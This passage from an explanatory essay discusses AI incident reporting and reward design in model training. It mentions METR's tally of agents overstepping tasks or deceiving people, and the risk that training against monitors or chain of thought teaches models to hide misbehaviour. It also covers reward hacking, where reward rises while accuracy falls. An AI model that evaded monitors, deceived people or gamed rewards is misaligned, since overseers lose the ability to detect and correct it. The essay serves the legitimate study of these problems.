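Answering that question would require more access than outsiders usually get. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. From public reports, private disclosures by companies and its own tests, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents overstepped their tasks or deceived people. Nobody has published a matching count of training runs in which nothing went wrong, so the incidents cannot give a failure rate for either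 kind of objective.

Companies also influence what becomes public. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol and could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

More reported failures may even reflect better monitoring. METR found the open misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and shared it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. Training that penalizes whatever a monitor catches makes the monitor another grader, and can teach a model to hide misbehaviour as well as to avoid it.

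For this reason METR praised OpenAI for not training against its models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. But OpenAI later found that it had sometimes trained against it by accident, and it analyzed whether this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

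### Which rewards developers use

Redwood Research's review also shows that OpenAI uses language-model judges in current training, which read records of a model's work and produce scores that help determine the reward. OpenAI's 2025 account of the GPT-4o update explains that rules are not enough because the company wants answers that are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its guidelines and liked by users, and a program can check only some of these qualities. OpenAI tries to balance many reward signals and acknowledges that each has its quirks.

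DeepSeek applies its learned helpfulness model only to R1's final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but applies its learned safety model to the whole response. For tasks such as writing, which have no reliable reward, it uses examples produced with human annotators and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. It regards longer reinforcement learning on such tasks as an unsolved problem and hopes for a more robust reward model.

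Verma (2026), working at a smaller scale on one or a few GPUs, makes a similar distinction in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* between preference tuning, which teaches taste through a learned judge, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Verma used only the second method and still saw a reward climb for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

One of Verma's remedies is to make other rewards depend on correctness. Suppose a search agent earns 1 point for a correct answer and up to 2 more for good habits, such as searching before answering. If the points are added together, a wrong answer with perfect habits earns 2 points, more than the 1 point for a correct answer with poor habits. If habits count only when the answer is correct, the wrong answer earns nothing. This remedy requires a reliable check of correctness, which open-ended tasks lack.

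Computation also affects these choices. Comparing an answer with a key takes almost none, while DeepSeek's helpfulness model has the same basic design as R1 and must read each summary it scores. A developer might therefore prefer a rule even if it is no more robust than a learned grader. Developers also use rules for mathematics and code, and learned graders for requests that nobody has a good rule for, so even a complete record of failures would partly measure how hard those tasks are to grade.
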